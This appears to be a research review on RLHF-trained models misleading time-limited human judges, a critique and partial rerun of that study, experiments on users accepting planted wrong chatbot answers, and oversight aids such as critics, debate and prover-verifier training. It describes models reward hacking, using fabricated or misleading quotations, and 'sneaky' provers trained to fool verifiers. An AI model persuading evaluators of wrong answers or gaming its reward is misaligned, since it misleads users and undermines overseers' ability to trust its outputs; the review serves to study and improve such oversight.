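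The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. Without the story, a reward model cannot check the argument's claims and can only score how convincing they sound. A fabricated quotation does not lower the model's score if it sounds right. This is an extreme case of the partial observability that Lang and colleagues describe, but here the story is withheld from the reward model and, for the most part, from the model being trained.

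The judges did have the story. The critique therefore concerns how the outputs came about, and leaves the people's verdicts on them untouched.

Chandna and colleagues complain that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these features. An appendix does list the inputs of the task-specific reward model, and the story is not among them. But the same table also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which received at least the story's beginning, so a reader could easily have assumed the list was abbreviated.

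The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code limited both the puzzle description and the program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues give two figures for the share of descriptions this cut off, about 35% in one place and roughly 30% in another. They suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to follow. The limit might explain some of the unreadable code, but it is less clear why it would make wrong programs pass simple tests.

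### What the partial rerun showed

The critics then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Because Llama 2 could not process that much text, they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

| Training run | Text available in training | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF |
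|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, Llama 2 | Start of the story for the model, none for the reward model | about 52% | about 50% |
| Rerun, Llama 3.1 | Full story for both | 49% | 72% |
| Rerun with the cuts restored, Llama 3.1 | Start of the story for the model, none for the reward model | not stated | little better than guessing |

With full stories, the training reward and accuracy rose together, even though the instructions told the model to aim for "clarity and persuasiveness". When the reward model had access to the evidence, learning to answer correctly was evidently a good way to raise the reward.

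The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The starting model scored no better than chance even when given the full story, which the critics attribute mostly to limited preparation before RLHF. Some of the gain may therefore come from ability the model already had but did not yet use. In the first stage of training, it also had to learn to finish its answer within the length limit. The new instructions describe a system that marks each quotation as genuine or not, which would help a reward model penalise invented ones. The original training had no such system.

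The last row of the table is an ablation, in which researchers change one part of a setup to see what that part does. The critics kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. The reward hacking did not return, but accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement in the full rerun.

This complicates the critics' case. Their summary says the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but if so, cutting the text again should have brought the hacking back. The newer model, the order of reasoning and answer, or the new instructions to the reward model must also have mattered, at least in combination with the missing text. Chandna and colleagues, who had a small academic budget, did not test these changes separately. Each run took about three days on eight powerful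 graphics processors.

The verdict also depends heavily on how reward hacking is defined. For this comparison, the critics required the training reward to rise and accuracy to fall. In the original study, accuracy fell by only about two points, which is a small difference on which to base a yes-or-no verdict. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near 50% may still be learning to persuade. Wen and colleagues defined unintended sophistry as approval rising out of proportion to correctness, and the ablation could fit that definition. Only human judges could settle whether it does, and the critics used none.

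Chandna and colleagues argue that a model must learn to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so a human study would find little once the reward hacking was gone. This argument is reasonable for the run with full stories, where the reward rose because the answers improved, but it is less persuasive for the ablation.

### The reply from Wen's group

When Chandna and colleagues first posted their critique in December 2025, they included a reply from Wen's group. In it, the group describes its study as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study what follows. The group argues that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design but deceiving people was not, since nobody instructed the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception.

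The group also defends the setup as realistic. Common training software shortens long texts, and many companies cannot afford to train on full ones, even if the leading laboratories can. The group argues that hiding the passage from the reward model is realistic too, because people with little time cannot check a long document either. The first author had also pointed out to the critics that judges in the earlier debate study did not see the full text of the story.

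The reply is partly convincing. A reward model trained on people's ratings always inherits some of the raters' ignorance, and the study included no direct request for deception. The Llama shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues studied also learned to make false claims when trained on feedback from an evaluator who could not see the facts.

But a judge with three minutes and the full passage can at least look up a quotation, while the reward model had no passage to search. The judges in the debate study also had help that the reward model lacked, including a tool that verified quotations. The paper presents its results as evidence about "standard, innocuous practices", in contrast to studies with rewards designed to be hacked, so a reader would not expect its reward model to be deliberately flawed. In its reply, the group concedes that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may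 disagree about where to draw the line, but it stands by its claim that the sophistry was unintended.

How common the flaws are matters more than whether they were deliberate. If a careful developer would normally notice that most of the reading material was missing, we can learn little from the experiment about careful developers.

### Whether the outputs misled the judges

There is good evidence that the judges approved many more wrong outputs after RLHF. They did so in all three comparisons, and they worked with full passages, did not know which model had written an output, and earned more when they were right. The critics' objections to the training do not affect these results, because how a model learned to write a wrong answer does not change whether the answer persuades someone.

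The result depends on the limits the judges worked under. Wen and colleagues did not test other time limits or judges of different ability, and they asked only whether each output was correct. Their experiment therefore does not show whether a person could catch these errors without a deadline. Untimed annotators settled the answers in QuALITY, which suggests that people can usually answer such questions given enough time, but those annotators did not see a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

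Some of the effect may also come from the weakness of the initial model. It was trained on 531 arguments and sometimes contradicted itself, and judges could reject its wrong answers for that alone. RLHF removed many of these contradictions. A more capable model might have few of them to begin with, so RLHF might raise its false positive rate by less.

### Whether ordinary RLHF produces such outputs

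The study is much weaker evidence for this broader claim because none of its three training runs cleanly tests RLHF as a competent developer would carry it out. Both reading runs trained a model on stories that usually lacked the answer and scored it with a reward model that received no story. The programming run replaced the reward model with two easy tests, chosen by the researchers to imitate the judges.

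The criticism weakens the programming result the least of the three. Most puzzle descriptions fit within the limit, and the critics said in the first version of their post that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there. But nobody has rerun the experiment. It most clearly shows that training on a few easy tests produces programs that pass easy tests, so it tells us as much about weak automatic checks as about human ratings.

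The critique does not show that ordinary RLHF is safe either. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not rerun the task-specific reward, which they expect to have the same faults. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. They question how much the incentive takes effect when the feedback comes from annotators. On that question, their rerun is the better evidence for tasks in which the reward model has the information it needs, because the setup was more realistic and accuracy improved substantially.

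The full rerun still did not measure how often judges approve wrong answers, which is what Wen and colleagues set out to study. In the rerun, 28% of the answers were wrong after RLHF, and nobody knows how convincing those were. Suppose that judges' false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study. Judges would then have approved about 24 wrong answers in every 100 outputs before RLHF (46.7% of 51) and about 20 afterwards (70.2% of 28). Fewer wrong answers would have got through, but those that remained would have been harder to catch.

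A direct test would be to have time-limited judges evaluate the outputs from each of the critics' runs. If false positives rose even when the model and the reward model had the full story, ordinary RLHF would be the likely cause. If they rose only in the runs without the full story, the main danger would be rewarding answers that the reward model cannot check.

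## How often users accept wrong answers from assistants

Wen and colleagues paid their judges to look for errors, but most people who consult a chatbot just want an answer. Researchers call it overreliance when such a user accepts a wrong answer. Several groups have measured this by planting errors in an assistant's replies and counting how many the users accepted.

Users in these experiments accepted wrong answers at rates from 6% to 96%. The rate depended on how sure they were of their own answer, what they knew about the assistant's record and which cases the researchers counted.

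### A chatbot that gives wrong answers on purpose

The most widely quoted figures come from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. The experiments were preregistered, so the hypotheses were recorded before the results were analysed. Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

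Most participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In Study 1, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot got 45.8% right. The rest got 71.0% right when the chatbot had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

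That is where the "about 80%" figure comes from. Another cited figure, 73.2%, pools all three experiments and a small online repeat of the first. It is lower partly because it includes people who earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they were right.

Both figures exclude questions on which people never consulted the chatbot. Across all questions for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, participants in Study 1 accepted that answer about 42% of the time (79.8% of 52.8%).

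The 80% figure also overstates how much harm the chatbot did, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Suppose 100 people ask the chatbot about a question it gets wrong. If they would otherwise have done as well as the group without a chatbot, about 54 would have been wrong without help. After asking, about 80 are wrong, so the chatbot is responsible for roughly 26 of the errors. The true number may be different if people mostly asked for help with questions they found hard.

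Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. In the pooled analysis, they count every accepted wrong answer as surrender. This would include a person who had already arrived at 10 cents and asked the chatbot to confirm it, or one who thought about the explanation and found it convincing. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people accept wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they do so without thinking.

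Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They averaged 77% confidence in their answers, compared with 65% for the group without a chatbot, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Study 2 gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it:

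| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

When people answered without the chatbot, the time limit lowered their accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It's unclear whether it also made people accept more wrong advice. The table shows almost no change, but another breakdown in the same paper implies that people under time pressure accepted about 80% of the wrong answers. They were also less able to correct wrong answers, replacing them with the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less often than people without a time limit.

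People who had 30 seconds per question and consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when the chatbot had the correct answer and 12.1% right when it had the wrong one. The first figure is well above what people achieved alone with no time limit.

With payment and feedback, people were better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted far fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones, but they still followed more than half of the wrong advice they received. They answered 45.5% of questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

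Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell from their results which of the two had an effect, or whether both did. Payment gives people a reason to check, and feedback lets them see that the chatbot makes mistakes.

### Assistants with a good or a bad record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of feedback alone more clearly, because participants were not paid for correct answers. They first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer.

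In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

The first two experiments ended with a question that the participant had been very unsure about. In Experiment 1, the 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, 95% switched if the assistant had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, another 128 students received no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference (90%, 88% and 89% switched).

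The assistant's final answer was correct about half the time, so not all of this switching was overreliance. In Experiment 1, however, an assistant with a perfect record succeeded 96% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, though this figure comes from only 24 conversations.

Experiment 3 was a harder test. For the final question, the researchers chose the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant then always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned the 420 students to receive feedback or not, and replaced the conversation with a one-line hint for about half of them. These are the shares who switched to the wrong answer:

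| Source and feedback | Source had always been right | Source had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

In the first row, people followed a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one only 21%. "Helpful" describes the assistant's earlier record, not its last piece of advice, which was wrong. The 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of to follow an assistant that had been right four times before.

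Feedback therefore protected people from an assistant that was always wrong, but it seems to have left them more exposed to a rare mistake by one that was usually right. Without feedback, an assistant with the same perfect record persuaded only 38%. Real assistants are much more like the one that was usually right, so a user who has checked an assistant's answers many times and found them correct may struggle to catch the next error.

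Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded more people than the one that had always been right (48% against 38%). The difference is not statistically significant, but the result suggests that people learned little about the assistant from four conversations full of false claims.

In the first four conversations without feedback, an assistant that disagreed with participants persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the correct answer, but only 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. People resisted many of the false claims, then trusted the same assistant on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

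People sometimes followed the assistant even when they had a low opinion of it. In Experiment 1, students who had seen it fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still switched to its answer. Some would have switched by chance because they were unsure of their own answers, and the researchers put this chance rate at about 40% on average.

Confidence helped people who were right resist wrong answers, but 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, though those who liked effortful thinking were somewhat harder. Shaw and Nave also found that people who liked effortful thinking did better when the chatbot was wrong.

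### Simple hints and human advisers

In Experiment 3, the one-line hint, which named an answer without giving reasons, persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for a conversation. Earlier experiments on explanations found that reasons and a fluent manner can raise trust in a wrong answer even when they contain little evidence.

The source's record also mattered for hints, provided that people received feedback. In the main analysis, it did not matter significantly more for conversations than for hints. The simplest explanation is that feedback teaches people how much to trust any source, and that a conversation adds persuasion.

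In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared an assistant built on GPT-5 with human advisers. They recruited American adults online and gave all of them feedback. Each adviser was right either every time or half the time in the first four conversations. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%.

In the final conversation, AI advisers with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, and those with a mixed record persuaded 55%. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% respectively, a difference too small to show that their record mattered. Both kinds of adviser argued for the truth about half the time in this conversation, so these percentages don't measure how often people accepted wrong answers.

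The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, so this does not mean that people trust a machine more than an expert. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned to them, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A person who hears such a claim may reasonably doubt the adviser even when the adviser's answer is correct.

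The human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% of the time when they argued for a falsehood. The AI persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time, a smaller gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Someone who defends a wrong answer badly gives the listener a reason to doubt it, which a fluent assistant may not do.

In the first conversation, before the AI had any track record, it already won 83% of disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in AI assistants and lose it only when they see evidence of failure.

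### Planted errors in more ordinary tasks

Two-option questions and trick problems are easy to score but unlike most work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three longer tasks to do with a chatbot based on GPT-4: ranking items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

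The chatbot ranked the survival items wrongly, altered 11 facts from the article and gave 20 false details about Copenhagen. In its summary of the article, for example, it changed the particulates that sneezing flushes out to "cells". It had instructions to defend any error that a user challenged. For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance by how many of the planted errors remained in the finished work.

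The researchers also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and looked for habits that went with high or low overreliance. In the trip task, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully at the start, and several reported having a rough plan before using the chatbot.

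A small group of people paused over the ranking task and questioned the chatbot, but then accepted its answer. They apparently suspected a problem, but they raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had made the error.

The study is more useful for showing how errors get into finished work than for estimating how often they do. Part of the link between copying and overreliance is automatic, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes any mistakes in it. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set 15-minute limits so that they would need its help. Those limits left little time to check every detail.

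### What is known about customers, patients and lawyers

Companies and public bodies increasingly offer their own chatbots, and users may assume the organisation has checked the answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people catch these chatbots' mistakes. They found that direct studies in real settings are rare, so most evidence comes from simulated tasks.

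One review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Nearly all the studies it covers measure whether people act on the answer, but fewer directly measure doubt or checking. If a study records only that someone accepted a false refund policy, the researchers can't tell whether that person had no doubts, had doubts but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Measuring satisfaction can't replace measuring these steps. In one experiment the review describes, people choosing a car enjoyed searching with an AI tool more than using ordinary search, even when the AI tool led them to less accurate decisions.

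In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled on a mistake of this kind. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer misleading information, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The customer could have found the mistake by comparing the two, but few people check a company's chatbot against its other pages.

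Lawyers have often failed to catch wrong AI outputs, despite a professional duty to check them. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents containing AI-invented citations. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving such false material by May 2026. This shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't give an acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many false citations lawyers caught before filing.

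In a controlled experiment summarised in the review, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. The language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than people using their usual resources.

The models here had most of the relevant knowledge, but it got lost in the conversation. This was a bigger problem than people believing wrong answers. Users may have left out important symptoms, or received a correct suggestion and not acted on it. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

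### When deferring to an assistant makes sense

A sensible policy can produce a high rate of accepted errors. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system that performs better than you do "may be adaptive or even optimal". Suppose an assistant is right 95 times in 100, and a user working alone would be right 70 times. If the user can't tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept every answer. The user then makes 5 mistakes instead of 30, but accepts 100% of the wrong answers.

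Checking also takes time. It is worth doing if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *t*

where *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the time an undetected error would cost and *t* is the time the check takes. Suppose an error would cost two hours and a check catches half of all errors. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worth at most three minutes. If it is wrong 50% of the time, a check is worth up to thirty.

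AI assistants in laboratory experiments are wrong far more often than most users have reason to expect. Someone used to a reliable assistant may spend three minutes checking an answer in an experiment that calls for thirty. The experiment will then record heavy overreliance, even though the same habit works well in that person's ordinary use. Participants also usually lose nothing by making a mistake.

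Although the chatbot in Study 1 misled people, it also helped them somewhat. If it was right on exactly half of the questions, their average accuracy was about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. At the accuracy rates in that study, a chatbot needs to be right only about 36% of the time to leave people better off overall. The threshold is low because people found the questions so hard. In Study 3, people who received payment and feedback did better on their own than those in Study 1, which raises the threshold to about 53%.

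The argument also applies to some of the most striking results from Jones and colleagues. People who gave up a correct answer for an assistant's wrong one had seen that assistant succeed four times out of four. Their own confident answers were right only slightly more than half the time, so on that evidence alone, switching was reasonable.

It is much harder to defend the students who followed an assistant after watching it fail four times in a row. Deferring is sensible only if the user has good grounds to think the assistant is usually right about this kind of question, so the argument does not justify trust that does not depend on the assistant's record. Without feedback, participants trusted the worst assistant as much as the best. An assistant's average accuracy can also be misleading if its errors are concentrated in the questions a particular user asks.

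Users also make mistakes by rejecting correct answers. In Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 79.8% of its wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of its correct ones. Good assistants give many more correct answers than wrong ones, so wrongly rejected answers can outnumber wrongly accepted ones. At the same rates, users of an assistant that is right 95 times in 100 would reject about seven correct answers and accept four wrong ones. Rejecting a correct answer does harm only if the user replaces it with a worse one or wastes time looking for another, but a campaign to make users more suspicious could easily do more harm than good.

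This argument for deferring to the assistant applies to users, who want good results without too much effort, but not to evaluators. An evaluator who approves everything because the assistant is usually right will agree with the gold label 95% of the time but catch none of the errors.

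## Methods that help people catch wrong outputs

Evaluators catch more errors when they have help checking. Researchers have tried giving them a model's written criticism of the output, a debate between two models, or answers written to be easy to check. Organisations can also change how they collect ratings and measure how many errors each evaluator misses.

### Written critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to point out flaws in short summaries. For example, one summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique was that the kingdom is in a video game. Annotators had no time limit and had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

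Some of the summaries contained a deliberate flaw that the writer had tried to hide. Annotators found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the critiques. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the true improvement could be between about 4 and 32 points.

The critiques don't seem to have led annotators to report many false flaws. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged that 73% of the flaws reported by unaided annotators were valid, compared with 71% for aided annotators. However, many of the extra flaws that aided annotators reported were minor. The annotators also did not have to approve or reject anything, so the experiment measured how often they found flaws, not their false positive rate.

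In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to review code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors edited the code to add subtle bugs and described each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run it.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors on their own. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews and partly because they did not know certain programming libraries. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a safe folder, but it checked only how the file's path began. CriticGPT caught that a folder with a similar name would pass the check.

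Some contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a first draft of their own review. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, but also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. They deleted some of CriticGPT's false claims, so they reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone. An evaluator who believes an invented bug may reject a correct program, so a critic that reduces false approvals can also increase false rejections. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

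OpenAI researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its critique. They agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

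The difference between 6% and 24% overstates how much the critiques helped. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which were probably worse than average. Some reviewers may also have agreed with a critique because it was persuasive.

### Debate and the single adviser

In a debate, two people or models defend different answers and a judge decides which is correct. A debater who makes a false claim risks having the opponent expose it. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

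Two early studies tested this with QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Wen and colleagues also used. The judges could not read the passage. They saw only the arguments and quotations, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who defended the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

Most of the debaters recruited by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, belonged to New York University's debate team. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models instead. The table shows how often human judges chose the correct answer:

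| Study and debaters | No arguments | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debate and a single adviser when GPT-4 did the arguing. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Human advisers were much better at defending wrong answers and persuaded judges 40% of the time.

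The average accuracy figures understate how much debate helps judges catch errors. Judges choosing between two answers picked the wrong one in 16% of human debates, compared with 40% of cases where a single human adviser defended a wrong answer. If the adviser defended right and wrong answers equally often, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest. If the adviser were instead honest nine times out of ten and judges responded in the same way, accuracy would rise to about 85%, roughly the same as for debate, but judges would still accept 40% of the wrong answers.

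Khan and colleagues examined every wrong verdict. In 74% of the wrong verdicts reached after talking with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence, which the adviser was hiding. In 67% of those reached after a debate, the debater with the correct answer had used poor evidence. Debate therefore works only if the honest side argues competently. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to 95–98%.

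These judges started with almost no information, so they had a lot to learn from the arguments and quotations. A judge who has the passage but only three minutes to search it, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, may benefit less. Verifying the quotations also matters, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the original would have no way to tell.

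### Newer tests of debate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) examined disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. Judges often have strong opinions about such claims before they hear any argument. Debate improved judges' accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for this increase is 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real effect. These before-and-after comparisons do not show whether two debaters help more than one good adviser would.

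Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 research that tested four oversight methods as games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that people find easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this might be necessary. The researchers trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions became longer and harder to follow. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. OpenAI, where the researchers worked,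 reported that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

The researchers then trained two models together. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
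2. Ask the prover to play either a "helpful" role, in which it should write correct solutions, or a "sneaky" one, in which it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Reward the prover for solutions that fit the role and convince the verifier, then add its new solutions to the verifier's training data.

In the most fully tested version, a solution that scored above its batch's average gained the difference if it fitted the prover's role and lost that amount if it did not. Any other solution lost one point. The prover's solutions in the sneaky role make the verifier harder to fool, and in the helpful role the prover then has to convince this stricter verifier.

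Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the prover wrote before training, and more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

Contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, though this was a pilot study with design flaws. The training thus produces both a system that writes convincing wrong answers and one that writes clear correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the convincing wrong answers to train critics.

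The method needs known answers during training, and the researchers tested it only on easy maths with fairly standard solutions. It also failed when the verifier was far too small or as large as the prover. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was correct, people did not become significantly better at checking its solutions. That version is closer to ordinary RLHF, but the test of it with people was also a flawed pilot.

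Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and a "translator" then rewrites its solutions to make them easier for less capable AI systems to check. Whether this also helps people is a separate question.

### Time, expertise and access to sources

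More time can make people much more accurate. QuALITY classes a question as hard if most people who had 45 seconds to look at the passage answered it wrong. People without a time limit were right on these questions 89% of the time. This comparison exaggerates how much time helps on a typical question, because the hard questions were chosen for the hurried readers' mistakes.

Time also helps only if evaluators use it and know what to look for. The contractors in the CriticGPT study spent nearly an hour on each program and still missed many bugs. In human debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round or giving judges a stronger incentive to be right. Judges in their study were ranked on a leaderboard, but their hourly pay did not depend on their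 verdicts. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, payment combined with feedback made users less likely to follow wrong advice.

Expertise needs to match the task. An experienced Python programmer may not know the library that a piece of code uses, so it helps to assign outputs by subject. Evaluators with similar backgrounds can also differ widely in accuracy. The better half of the judges in the human debates were each right at least 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the whole group. Some of them were probably lucky, because the researchers identified the better half from the same results. A fairer method would select evaluators with one set of questions and measure their accuracy on another.

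Access to sources makes invented evidence easier to catch. When Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations from their debates, model judges became less accurate. Most human judges who completed a questionnaire said they relied mainly on quotations. But genuine quotations can also mislead, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, so evaluators need a searchable copy of the whole source as well.

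### Separate scores for correctness and style

A single overall score mixes an answer's accuracy with its tone, length and layout. A developer who collects a separate score for each quality can see when an answer is well written but wrong, and can decide how much each quality should count in training.

McAleese and colleagues had people rate critiques of code on several separate questions, because a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim may be more useful than one that makes two accurate but trivial points. Raters judged whether a critique was comprehensive, whether it caught a particular known bug, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. They also gave an overall score for helpfulness, which could take style into account.

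Asking raters separate questions does not guarantee that they will judge each one independently, as Hosking and colleagues found with off-topic answers. Having different people judge correctness and style may help, and so may asking for specific facts instead of general impressions. Raters in the CriticGPT study agreed more when they had a description of the known bug to compare with the critique.

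### Estimating a false positive rate from seeded errors

An organisation usually cannot tell how many wrong outputs an evaluator approves, because it doesn't know which outputs are wrong. It can add seeded errors, which are outputs with a known mistake, to the evaluator's ordinary work. The share of seeded errors approved is an estimate of the evaluator's false positive rate. Saunders and colleagues used hidden flaws in much the same way to measure how much their critiques helped.

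Suppose an evaluator reviews 400 outputs in a month, of which 40 contain seeded errors, and approves 12 of these 40. The estimated false positive rate is 12/40, or 30%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/40) ≈ 0.14

Here *p* is the estimated rate and *n* is the number of seeded errors. The true rate is therefore probably between 16% and 44%. To reduce the margin to 5 percentage points, the organisation would need about 323 seeded errors.

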